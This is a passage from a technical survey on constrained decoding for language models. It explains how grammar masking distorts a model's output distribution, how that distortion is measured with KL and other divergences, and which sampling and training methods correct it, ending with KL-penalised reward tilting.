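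The error grows when relevance is concentrated in a few documents, because it then matters a lot whether the collection includes them. In simulations with 1,024 tokens and three-token identifiers, the divergence rose from about 0.19 with nearly even relevance to about 6 with highly concentrated relevance. Wu and colleagues also tested this on MS MARCO, a public set of 8.8 million passages. The error fell quickly as a uniformly drawn collection grew, and it was much larger when they drew documents in proportion to their relevance. The relevance scores came from another ranking model, so these tests only approximate the perfect model in the theory.

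### Why the survival probability is hard to compute

The correct rule requires computing h for every allowed token at every step, and h is a sum over all valid continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text ends in the word "love". Computing it directly means adding up the probabilities of all sequences with that ending, and the number of these sequences grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens.

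Some constraints avoid the problem. If the rule only fixes how the text begins, the system can start generation from that opening. If only a few outputs are valid, such as four permitted labels, it can run the model on each one and add up the probabilities.

A simpler model would also make h manageable. In a finite-state Markov model, the next-token probabilities depend only on the model's current state, and the number of states is limited. A program can compute h once for each combination of model state and grammar state and reuse it for every text that reaches that combination. A neural language model has no such small set of states, because its next-token probabilities can depend on the entire text so far. Two texts can therefore be at the same point in the grammar and have very different chances of ending validly. The engines in the previous section can store masks by grammar state because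 a mask depends only on the grammar, but h also depends on the model.

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, show that there is probably no efficient general method for conditioning exactly on the whole output. They take a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and construct a model that first writes m random bits, one for each variable. If the bits make the formula true, the model stops immediately. Otherwise, it writes one more token and then stops. The only constraint is that the text must end right after the m bits, so the probability of satisfying it is the number of solutions to the formula divided by 2ᵐ. Computing that probability exactly would therefore give the number of solutions, but counting them is #P-hard, and no efficient method is known. A similar argument shows that finding the single most probable valid output is also hard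 in general.

The rule in this proof is about as simple as a rule can be, so the difficulty comes from the model. The same obstacle applies to requests such as a line of exactly twelve syllables or a last word that rhymes with "time". But the proof concerns the worst case and uses an artificial model, so it does not show that h is equally hard to compute for a trained language model on a typical JSON schema. It also does not rule out estimating h. A program can sample many continuations from the model and count the valid ones, but if h is one in a million, it will need about a million samples to find one. The methods in the section on correcting the distortion are ways to estimate h with less computation.

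## Measuring the departure from the unconstrained distribution

Researchers usually use KL divergence to measure how far the constrained decoder's distribution is from the base distribution and from the exact conditional distribution, partly because they can then calculate one divergence from the other.

### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions a and b over the same outcomes, KL divergence is:

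KL(a||b) = Σ a(x) × log(a(x) / b(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution a from a distribution b is the average, over outcomes drawn from a, of the logarithm of the ratio of a's probability to b's. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and each bit corresponds to a factor of two in that ratio. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

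Suppose a model answers `Yes` with probability 0.9 and `No` with probability 0.1, and an altered version gives each answer probability 0.5. KL(altered||original) is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or 0.74 bits, while KL(original||altered) is 0.53 bits. The first is larger because it weights each log ratio by the altered version's probabilities. `No` changed by the larger factor, becoming five times as likely, and its log ratio has a weight of 0.5 in the first calculation but 0.1 in the second.

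A mask makes one direction of the KL divergence infinite and leaves the other finite. If it forbids `Yes`, the masked distribution q gives `No` probability 1, and KL(q||p) is log(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. KL(p||q) contains the term 0.9 × log(0.9/0), which is infinite. It would still be infinite if the forbidden token had a probability of one in a billion, so KL(p||q) can't be used to distinguish a mild mask from a severe one. KL(q||p) stays finite because the softmax gives every token some probability. Reddy and colleagues call KL(q||p) the "reverse" divergence, but papers use that label differently, so the only unambiguous way to specify the direction is to give the order of the arguments.

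### The cost of one masked step

Masking multiplies the probability of every allowed token by 1/α(s), where α(s) is the feasible mass. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore the same for all allowed tokens, and so is its average:

KL(q(· | s) || p(· | s)) = log(1/α(s))

The departure is 0 bits when the feasible mass is 1, 1 bit when it is 0.5, and 3.64 bits when it is 0.08, as in the earlier example with the two brackets.

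No other distribution over the allowed tokens is this close to the model. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives a short proof. Let r be any distribution that uses only allowed tokens. For those tokens, p equals α times q, and substituting this into the definition gives:

KL(r||p) = KL(r||q) + log(1/α)

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when r equals q. In the bracket example, choosing `{` and `[` with equal probability would give a divergence of 3.69 bits from the unconstrained distribution. Always choosing `{`, as greedy decoding does, gives 4.32 bits.

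Mathematicians call the closest point in a permitted set a projection, so Reddy and colleagues describe constrained decoding as a series of projections.

### The projection tax

Over a whole output, the masked probability is the base probability divided by the feasible mass at every step. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

KL(q||p) = average under q of [log(1/α₁) + log(1/α₂) + … + log(1/αₙ)]

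Reddy and colleagues call this total the "projection tax". In the five-bit example, `00000` contributes four bits, one for each forced zero, and a string that starts with 1 contributes none. Each case makes up half of the masked samples, so the tax is the average of the two, 2.00 bits.

They want a low tax because it limits how far any average score can move. For a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the masked and unmasked averages to the square root of half the KL divergence, measured with natural logarithms. Once the tax is 2.89 bits, this limit reaches 1, which is the largest difference possible, so it no longer rules anything out. A single step that every output must pass through is enough to raise the tax above that level if its feasible mass is below 0.135.

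Using the base model as the reference also weakens the argument. Reddy and colleagues score invalid outputs as zero, so the base model's average score cannot exceed p(E), the probability that it writes something valid. If the model almost never writes JSON unprompted, its average is close to zero, and staying close to the base model does not indicate quality.

Le deals with part of this problem by comparing the masked and unmasked continuations only after a field name is in the text. The mask forces the model to write the field names in a JSON object, and a long, unusual name can add many bits to the divergence. Starting after the name leaves out those bits but keeps the name's influence on what follows. Le uses this comparison as a theoretical argument and does not measure the divergence.

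### The price of the constraint and the avoidable distortion

Part of the tax is a cost that no decoding method can avoid. For a valid output, p(x) equals p(E) × p(x | E). Substituting this into KL(q||p) splits the logarithm in two, and since p(E) is a constant, its average is just itself:

KL(q||p) = log(1/p(E)) + KL(q || p(· | E))

This decomposition holds for any distribution q that produces only valid outputs, whether or not it comes from masking. The first term is the divergence that the constraint makes unavoidable, and it depends on the model, the prompt and the rule. The second is the distortion, which is zero only if q is the exact conditional distribution. The exact conditional distribution is therefore the closest to the base model of all distributions over valid outputs.

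In the five-bit example, p(E) is 17/32, so the constraint alone contributes log(32/17), or 0.91 bits, to the divergence. Masking makes `00000` 8.5 times as likely as it should be and each of the other valid strings 17/32 times as likely. This distortion adds ½ log(8.5) + ½ log(17/32), or 1.09 bits, for a total of 2.00 bits.

Masking minimizes the divergence at each step but has a higher total than exact sampling. It adds nothing at the first step, then four bits of divergence in half of all samples, for an average of 2 bits. An exact sampler adds 0.677 bits at the first step by shifting probability from 0 to 1. It then adds four bits in only one of 17 samples, or 0.235 on average, which brings the total to 0.912.

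A large tax alone does not show that masking caused much distortion. In a small example from Alpay and Senturk, the only valid outputs are `a` and `ba`. The model starts with `a` 60% of the time and with `b` 40% of the time, and it then finishes validly 10% of the time after `a` and 1% of the time after `b`. The tax is 4.65 bits, more than twice that of the five-bit example, but the price accounts for 3.97 bits and the distortion for only 0.68. A JSON wrapper that every valid answer shares can add dozens of bits to the tax without causing any distortion. A small tax does show that the distortion is small, because the distortion can never exceed the tax.

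The departure is unavoidable only for a given model and prompt. Describing the format in the prompt, or adding a draft answer as in draft-conditioned decoding (see the section on correctness), changes p and can raise p(E). A large departure can also do harm that exact sampling would not prevent, such as wrong answers caused by having to write JSON at all.

### What other divergences detect

The table applies several measures to the five-bit example. In each column, a is the first distribution named and b is the second.

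| Measure | Masked, base | Exact conditional, base | Masked, exact conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(a\|\|b) | 2.00 bits | 0.91 bits | 1.09 bits |
| KL(b\|\|a) | infinite | infinite | 0.68 bits |
| Total variation | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.41 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Rényi, order 2 | 3.09 bits | 0.91 bits | 2.17 bits |
| Rényi, infinite order | 4.00 bits | 0.91 bits | 3.09 bits |

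Both directions of KL divergence are finite in the last column because the two distributions give nonzero probability to the same strings. KL(q || p(· | E)) gives most weight to outputs that masking produces too often, here `00000`, while KL(p(· | E) || q) gives most weight to outputs that masking produces too rarely. Wu and colleagues used the second for document retrieval, where giving a document too little probability is a serious error.

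Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs, is the easiest measure to interpret. The 0.44 in the last column means that `00000` takes up an extra 44% of the samples. Total variation from the base model is 0.47 for both masking and exact conditioning. Neither method lowers the probability of any valid output, so both move exactly 1 − p(E) of the probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. Their total variation from the base model is therefore always equal and cannot be used to detect distortion.

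The Jensen–Shannon divergence mixes the two distributions in equal parts and averages the KL divergence of each from the mixture. It is symmetric and stays finite when a mask removes tokens. It detects the distortion, as the 0.41 and 0.29 in the table show, but it cannot exceed one bit, so it barely distinguishes between severe masks. At a single step, lowering the feasible mass from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million doubles KL(q||p) from 13.3 to 26.6 bits, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only from 0.999 to 1.000. Unlike KL divergence, it also does not add up over tokens.

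Rényi divergences are a family with an adjustable order k:

Dₖ(q||p) = log(Σ q(x)ᵏ × p(x)¹⁻ᵏ) / (k − 1)

Rényi divergence of order k becomes KL divergence as k approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to the outputs whose probability rose by the largest factor, and the infinite order depends only on the largest rise. Exact conditioning multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same factor, so every order gives 0.91 bits, the negative base-2 log of the base model's probability of producing a valid output. Masking makes `00000` sixteen times as likely as under the base model and leaves the other valid strings unchanged, so the divergence rises from 2.00 bits at order 1 to 4.00 bits at infinite order. Such a spread between orders is a sign of distortion. However, high orders largely ignore outputs that have become too rare, and a single freak output can determine the result.

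### Estimating the tax and the price

The KL divergence of a masked sampler's output distribution from the unconstrained model's is easy to estimate, because the program already has the logits and the mask. At each step, it adds up the probabilities of the allowed tokens before rescaling them and saves the logarithm of the total. Summing these logarithms over each output, averaging the sums over many masked samples, and flipping the sign gives the estimate. Both distributions have to use the same sampling temperature.

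Reddy and colleagues plot the running total against the position in the text. The curve cannot fall, because each step adds zero or more, so a rise alone is not evidence of a problem. The curve is steep where the format overrides the model, but distortion does not always arise there. In the five-bit example, the curve is still flat when the error occurs.

Counting the allowed tokens doesn't measure their total probability. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) defines a diagnostic called free_bits, which sums the logarithm of the number of allowed tokens over all steps. A step where only a colon is allowed adds zero, whether the model gave the colon a probability of 0.99 or 0.001. The paper presents free_bits as a description of the mask, not of the model's probabilities.

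If only the finished texts are available, a researcher can run them through the unconstrained model and compute the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p over the tokens. (Its exponential is perplexity, a common measure of fluency.) Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) did this for TypeScript programs in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, generating ten solutions to each task with a type checker masking the model's tokens and ten without. At a temperature of 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less likely under the model on 22% of tasks and more likely on 2%, averaged over model-benchmark combinations. At a temperature of 1, the figures were 15.5% and 0.8%. The least likely programs were those that hit the time or length limit. For a small Gemma model, the difference disappeared on tasks that both methods solved correctly.

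Log-likelihood captures only part of the divergence. KL(q||p) is the average negative log-likelihood of a whole output under p minus the entropy of q, which measures how varied the outputs are. In the five-bit example, every string has a log-likelihood of −5 bits, so masked, exact and unconstrained samples would all score the same. Masking reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 3, which accounts for the entire 2-bit divergence. A decoder that always returned the model's most likely output would score very well on likelihood but still be far from the base distribution.

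Separating the divergence that the constraint makes unavoidable from the distortion added by masking requires p(E), which is hard to estimate by counting when valid outputs are rare. Another way to estimate it is to multiply the feasible masses along each masked sample and average the products, but a few rare samples can dominate this average. In the earlier example with `aa` and `ba` as the only valid strings, 90% of masked samples are `aa`, with a product of 0.01, and the rest are `ba`, with a product of 0.99. The true p(E) is 0.108, and the distortion is 2.77 bits. Ten samples have a 35% chance of containing only `aa`, in which case the estimate of p(E) would be 0.01 and the estimated distortion would be zero.

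*AdapTrack* (2025), which proposes a way to correct the distortion, avoids estimating p(E) by comparing methods on the same problem. Since p(E) is then the same for every method, any difference in KL(q||p) is a difference in distortion. According to the paper, comparing these values between problems is meaningless.

*AdapTrack* estimates q from the output frequencies in 2,000 samples per problem, or 100 for the five-bit task. This works well for a set of 17 strings. For more varied outputs it overstates the divergence, because a distribution estimated from 2,000 samples has at most 11 bits of entropy, even if the method's real entropy is higher.

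### Measured values

Researchers can calculate the distortion exactly when there are few enough valid outputs to enumerate. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* did this for the open model Qwen3-8B, using sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings. The total variation distance between the masked and exact conditional distributions ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets up to 16 characters long, it was 0.996, so the two distributions hardly overlapped. Without constraints, the model had about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid bracket string, so even the exact conditional distribution has a KL divergence of about 23 bits from the unconstrained one.

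The same paper repeated the bracket test with a toy model and found a total variation of 0.418. Masked strings were longer, averaging 5.85 in length compared with 2.77 under the exact conditional distribution, and more deeply nested. A single divergence value would not have shown either difference. Both kinds of test use tiny, closed sets of outputs, so the figures may not apply to schemas with long text fields.

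For ordinary formats, most published figures are for the tax, the negative log of the feasible mass. In the toy JSON case from Reddy and colleagues, the mask allowed only about 1% of the vocabulary, and the feasible mass stayed below 0.53. The tax was therefore at least 0.92 bits on every token, and far higher on the first few, where the mass was near zero.

Reddy and colleagues also report average feasible masses for six models answering MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in JSON. The averages ranged from 0.46 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B. Whether they are arithmetic or geometric averages over tokens, they imply a tax of at least 1.13 bits per token for the first model and 0.32 for the second. Over a 200-token answer, the tax would total at least 226 and 64 bits, respectively. Determining how much of this was distortion would require p(E).

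The tax is somewhat predictive of accuracy. Across sampled drafts, Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the summed logarithm of the feasible mass and whether the final answer was correct. Problem difficulty may explain some of this correlation, since harder problems tend to need longer solutions and every extra token can add to the tax. When they used the feasible mass to choose among five drafts, accuracy was 47.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 35.2% for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 50.0% and 39.4% for a simple majority vote.

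## Correcting the distortion by sampling or by training

Rejection sampling on whole outputs follows the exact conditional distribution but can discard most of its samples. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the SQLite database engine. Only 2 of 500 samples satisfied their grammar. At that rate, a hundred valid scripts would take about 25,000 attempts.

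Researchers have therefore looked for methods that approximate the same distribution with compute requirements closer to those of masking. Most of these methods either estimate the survival probability h, which masking leaves out, or correct for its omission afterwards. Two papers from 2026 instead train the model with the mask in place, which changes the target distribution.

### Learning from earlier samples

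Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, short for adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures. It stores an estimate of h for every prefix it has visited. An unvisited prefix gets an estimate of 1 if the grammar allows it and 0 if not, so the first output is an ordinary masked sample. ASAp then works backwards through the finished text, replacing the estimate at each prefix with the average of the estimates one token further on, weighted by the base probabilities. For the next sample, it multiplies each token's base probability by the current estimate for the prefix that token would produce and rescales, as in the exact next-token rule.

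In the five-bit example, where the valid strings are `00000` and everything that starts with 1, suppose ASAp first produces `10110`. The mask removed nothing along this path, so no estimate changes, and the second sample again starts with 0 half the time. Suppose the second sample is `00000`. After `0000`, half of the probability belonged to a forbidden 1, so the estimate for `0000` falls from 1 to 1/2. The estimate for `000` becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the one for `00` becomes 1/8 and the one for `0` becomes 1/16. The third sample starts with 0 with this probability:

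(1/2 × 1/16) / (1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/17

This is the correct value. However, ASAp had to return the overproduced string once before it could correct for it.

Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true h and converge to it as the number of samples grows. Convergence can take very long in a realistic grammar because it has so many prefixes to visit. They drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems in program synthesis and sentence parsing, and on some problems the divergence barely improved. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples and masking produced 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 and masking produced 363. The paper reports that ASAp produced 38% more correct samples than masking by geometric mean, but 73% fewer on the string problems that both methods solved.

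The bookkeeping is also slow. Özgü and colleagues measured 16.6 seconds per sample for ASAp and 3.0 for masking on small grammars for bit-vector expressions. With a full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample.

### Revising finished outputs

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from a finished masked sample and revises it repeatedly. In the version by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the program keeps a randomly chosen opening part of the current text x and regenerates the rest under the mask, which gives a candidate y. It then replaces x with y with this probability:

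min(1, [p(y) × r(x | y)] / [p(x) × r(y | x)])

Here r(y | x) is the probability of proposing y when the current text is x. The target probabilities are p(y)/p(E) and p(x)/p(E), but p(E) cancels, so the program never has to compute it.

In the simplest variant, called Restart, every candidate is a fresh masked sample. The fraction then reduces to the product of the feasible masses along y divided by the product along x. In the five-bit example, that product is 1/16 for `00000` and 1 for every other valid string, so a proposed move away from `00000` is always accepted and a proposed move to it is accepted with probability 1/16. The probability of `00000` starts at 0.5, falls to 0.27, 0.16 and 0.10 over the first three steps, and is within 0.001 of 1/17 after ten.

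Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distribution steadily approaches the exact conditional one, as long as the program sometimes regenerates the whole text. Ten steps can require ten extra generations per output. They tested ten steps with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the problems from Park and colleagues. Restart's KL divergence from the base distribution was about a fifth of masking's and less than an eighth of ASAp's after the same number of steps. This measure includes the divergence that the constraint makes unavoidable, so the order of the methods is more informative than the ratios.

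They also tried the samples in fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by running a program on many mutated inputs. Each method supplied 100 valid SQLite scripts as a starting point. After an hour, the fuzzer had reached 28.3% of SQLite's code branches from the scripts generated with masking, 29.9% from ASAp's and 33.7% from those of Priority, the best MCMC variant. Priority tends to regenerate from points where the model was uncertain.

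### Weighting parallel samples

A program can also generate a batch of masked samples and correct for the distortion when choosing among them. It weights each sample by the product of its feasible masses, which the masked sampler has already computed, and then picks one sample with probability proportional to its weight. This is importance weighting, and Loula and colleagues call the samples particles. If five of ten particles in the five-bit example are `00000`, their total weight is 5/16 and the total weight of the other five is 5, so the program returns `00000` with probability 1/17. With only two particles, both are `00000` a quarter of the time, and the program then has to return `00000` whatever the weights are. Averaged over all batches of two, the probability of returning `00000` is still 0.28. The output distribution converges to the exact conditional distribution as the number of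 particles grows.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation. After each token, the program multiplies every particle's weight by the feasible mass at that step. When the weights become uneven, it replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones, so it stops extending unpromising prefixes. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* reports that this takes about as much computation as beam search. The correction is delayed, because the weight of a particle starting with 0 drops only once the mask removes a later token.

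Loula and colleagues also multiplied the weights by the results of checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running a partial program on a test case. They tested the method on data-science code, SQL queries, goal inference and molecule design. With it, small open models outperformed models more than eight times their size, and it needed 5 to 10 times fewer particles than methods that apply the constraint only to finished texts. In their experiments, the weights, the extra checks and the resampling all contributed to the gains, so correcting the mask's distortion accounts for only part of the improvement. The extra checks also change the target, because they add information about quality that a grammar lacks.

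When a constraint is slow to check, Lipkin and colleagues draw and check one token at a time instead of testing the whole vocabulary. A companion algorithm computes the weights that turn these local choices into samples from the global target. The number of checks grows as the constrained and unconstrained distributions diverge, so the method is faster for models that already tend to satisfy the constraint.

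### Backtracking within one output

*AdapTrack* corrects an output while the model is still writing it. In the paper's example, a programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants to compute the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice is `torch.matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version. Its second choice, with a probability of 19%, is the current name, `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. Other valid functions also start with `matrix`, so the mask allows that token, and the model picks it with a probability of 60.46%. After `matrix_`, the model gives `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the mask forbids it. The most likely result is then `matrix_power`, at 57.7%, although the unconstrained model gave it only 0.2%.

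The program keeps the same kind of estimates as ASAp but applies them immediately. Once it finds that `rank` is forbidden, the corrected probability of `matrix` drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. It keeps `matrix` with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%. Otherwise, it deletes `matrix` and everything after it, then picks another token. In the five-bit example, a first 0 must pass four such tests, with probabilities of 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. These tests reduce its probability from 1/2 to exactly 1/17 while generating a single output.

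The paper proves that the sampler follows the model's constrained distribution given the dead ends it has found so far. In a test on 419 functions renamed between versions of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B named the correct function in 11.0% of cases with masking and 50.6% with backtracking. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, StarCoder2 7B improved from 29.8% to 41.4%. Both datasets concentrate on renamed functions, where masking is especially likely to lead to a dead end. The gain was smaller on HumanEval, a set of general programming problems, where Qwen2.5 Coder 7B improved from 64.2% to 69.2%.

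Backtracking took 20% to 60% more model calls than masking on the TensorFlow functions. Limiting backtracking to between two and eight tokens preserved most of the benefit.

### Estimating survival in advance

ASAp and backtracking detect dead ends during generation. Dang and colleagues estimate h beforehand with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model with a fixed number of internal states. They train it on samples from the language model and combine it with a finite automaton for the constraint. For each pair of a Markov model state and an automaton state, they can then compute the probability of a valid ending within the remaining length. These probabilities guide the choice of tokens, and sequential Monte Carlo corrects for the simpler model's errors, so the output converges to the language model's exact conditional distribution as the number of particles grows.

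With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 function-calling requests, this method got 70.5% right with four particles, while sequential Monte Carlo with an ordinary mask got 69.7% with sixteen. Some of the difference comes from unfinished or otherwise invalid outputs, which made up 4.6% of the masked results at sixteen particles and none of this method's results. On SQL queries, the method scored 67.9% with four particles, compared with 65.4% for the mask, but with a single particle it scored 56.2%, compared with 59.8%. Generation took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. The method also requires a finite automaton, which rules out grammars with unlimited nesting.

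Özgü and colleagues use two states that the grammar engine already tracks. The parser state records the position in the grammar, and the lexer state records which words could still complete the characters written so far. After `bv`, for example, the lexer state shows that only the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor` are possible, while the parser state does not change until the word is complete. The researchers generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs, label every step by whether the finished text was valid, and train a small classifier to predict that label from the two states and the next token. During generation, the program multiplies each allowed token's probability by the classifier's estimate of h.

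This method does not converge to the exact conditional distribution, even with more training data, because texts that share the same states can differ in survival probability. Özgü and colleagues tested it with Mistral-7B on 14 bit-vector grammars, using logistic regression as the classifier. KL(p(· | E) || q), where q is a method's output distribution, was lower than for masking on 12 of the grammars. The method was also fast, averaging 2.5 seconds per output. This was slightly less than masking, probably because the outputs were shorter. On four SQL queries the results were mixed, and masking remained best on the only query that joined two tables.

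The comparison covers only valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples, with both distributions rescaled over that set. If masking often produces a string that the model almost never writes by itself, the comparison leaves that string out. The classifier also needs valid examples to learn from, and with the SQLite grammar, 1,000 samples would contain about four valid outputs.

### Training with the mask in place

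Ordinary training penalises a model by −log p(y | s), where y is the correct next token after the text s. In *Constraint-Aware Training* (Kim, 2026), this loss splits into two parts:

−log p(y | s) = log(1/α(s)) − log(p(y | s) / α(s))

The first part of the loss depends only on the feasible mass α(s) and penalises probability on forbidden tokens. The second part is the loss of the masked distribution. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the mask forbids the last one, and the first is correct. With natural logarithms, the total loss of 1.20 is 0.51 for the probability on the forbidden token plus 0.69 for the choice between the allowed ones. Constraint-aware training drops the 0.51 because the mask will remove the forbidden token.

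Kim proves that this training minimises the KL divergence from the next-token frequencies in the training texts to the masked distribution. Because all the training texts are valid, these frequencies already reflect which beginnings lead to valid endings. If the model matched them perfectly, the program could reproduce the distribution of the training texts with only a mask, without h. However, the target is now the distribution of the training texts, which can differ from how the base model distributes probability among valid outputs.

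Training with the mask also leaves the total probability of the allowed tokens, the feasible mass, undetermined. Suppose the mask allows two tokens and removes a third, and the training texts contain the first allowed token four times as often as the second. Unmasked probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 then have the same loss as 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, because both become 0.8 and 0.2 after masking. Importance weights computed from the feasible mass would therefore add distortion.

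Kim tested this on small transformers and invented languages. In one task, the model had to choose among 12 permitted variable names out of 61. The constraint-aware models trained on 2.4 million examples had an average excess loss of 0.0004, compared with 0.007 for models that also used the mask but were trained ordinarily on 36 million examples. The experiments do not show whether the advantage holds for large models or natural text.

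*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a pretrained model with reinforcement learning. For each input, the model samples three outputs under the mask, and a beam search adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores them without the mask. The reward combines how probable the output is given the input and how well the copy can reconstruct the input from the output. Training raises the probability of outputs that score above the others in their group, and a KL penalty discourages drift from the original model.

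The model trains only on outputs that the mask allows, and the reward concentrates probability on the best-scoring ones. Matching the exact conditional distribution would instead require keeping the original ratios between the probabilities of valid outputs. The reconstruction score can even favour an output that was unlikely under the original model, because that output retains more of the input.

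Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into written labels for signs, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in text. Training improved greedy masked decoding by 9.8 points on average. For the smallest model, it raised the translation score from 34.2 to 57.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. After training, each output takes no more computation than ordinary greedy decoding, but a new grammar requires another training run. On finding names, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model with beam search still outscored the trained one, 85.7 to 78.7.

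### Whether a closer match gives better answers

The sampling methods are based on the assumption that the exact conditional distribution is worth recovering. But if the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, that distribution does too. Masking could then do better by accident, if it happens to produce the wrong answer less often than the exact distribution would.

Tuccio and colleagues showed that a model's own probabilities can be a poor guide to quality. When they rewarded the smallest model only for outputs to which the frozen copy gave high probability, its score for classifying abstracts fell from 38.4 to 28.8. This training pushes the model toward the most probable outputs instead of having it sample in proportion to probability, so it tests the model's ranking more than exact conditioning.

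They also applied sampling corrections to the untrained model, using ten particles. On translation, importance weighting scored 30.2 and sequential Monte Carlo 23.6, both below the 33.9 for greedy masked decoding. On classifying abstracts, importance weighting scored 44.2, above the 40.0 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. These runs are weak evidence about the exact conditional distribution because they included scores for reconstructing the input or for task-specific checks, and returned the output with the highest estimated probability instead of a random sample.

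In the fuzzing experiment, all the MCMC variants reached more of SQLite's code after ten steps than masking did. But the variants further from the exact conditional distribution reached slightly more branches than the closer ones. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that Priority may explore more variants of the same output, which suits a fuzzer.

Other results favour a closer match to the target distribution. Loula and colleagues found that their best-performing methods also had the lowest divergence from it. In the string problem where masking produced 363 correct programs and ASAp only 69, masking also had the lower divergence, so this apparent failure of correction fits the same pattern. The renamed functions illustrate why a closer match can help. The model already ranked the correct function second, but masking made it write one to which it had assigned a very low probability.

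Dang and colleagues made the most direct comparison because their reference was a set of exact samples, drawn by rejection sampling on the same function-calling requests. As they added particles, accuracy rose towards that of the exact samples. When they combined ordinary masking with sequential Monte Carlo, accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points between two and sixteen particles.

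## Soft constraints, and divergence as a penalty or a limit

Unlike exact conditioning, a soft constraint can change the relative probabilities of valid outputs, and it may change them too much. A model that maximised only a politeness score would write the same very polite sentence every time. To prevent this, researchers either subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence from the base distribution, or limit how large that divergence can be.

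### Reward minus a penalty

A reward r(x) is a number that rates a whole output x. Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn more reward, and researchers in that field use the word "policy" for the distribution they adjust, written π here. The usual objective is to find the policy that maximises:

(average of r(x) under π) − β × KL(π||p)

The positive number β is the price of divergence. With a β of 0.5, moving one nat further from the base distribution pays off only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.5. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.)

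Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give a short proof that the best policy is a tilted version of the base distribution:

t(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs. Taking the logarithm and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(t(x)/p(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(x) turns the objective into:

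β log Z − β × KL(π||t)

The policy affects only the second term, which is zero when π equals t and negative otherwise.

Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs rhyme, and the reward is 1 for rhyming outputs and 0 for the rest. With a β of 1, tilting multiplies the odds of a rhyme by e, from 1:9 to about 2.7:9, and the share of rhyming outputs rises to 23%. With a β of 0.25, tilting multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55, and the share rises to 86%.

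A hard constraint is the limiting case in which the reward is 0 for every output in the valid set E and minus infinity for every other output. Then, for any β, exp(r(x)/β) is 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, Z equals p(E), and t is exactly p conditioned on E. If the reward is instead 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, t converges to the same distribution as β approaches zero.

### The tilt one token at a time

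To sample from t token by token, a program needs to know what each prefix is worth. Let g(s) be the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the outputs that the base model would write if it continued from the text s. The total tilted probability of all outputs that begin with s is the base probability of s, times g(s), divided by Z. Dividing this total for sv by the total for s gives:

t(v | s) = p(v | s) × g(sv) / g(s)

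This is the exact next-token rule for hard constraints, with g in place of the survival probability h. When the reward is 0 or minus infinity, g is the probability of a valid ending, so it equals h. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the rule for language models from older results in reinforcement learning. *PITA* (2025) proves it by working backwards from the last token.

Scoring only the current token gives a different result from the exact rule. Suppose a reply opens with `Honestly` or `Thanks`, each with probability 0.5. The rest of the reply is polite 10% of the time after `Honestly` and 90% of the time after `Thanks`, and the reward multiplies the weight of a polite reply by 9. Then g, the average multiplier over possible continuations, is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 = 1.8 after `Honestly` and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 = 8.2 after `Thanks`. The exact rule opens with `Thanks` 82% of the time, and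 90% of all replies are polite.

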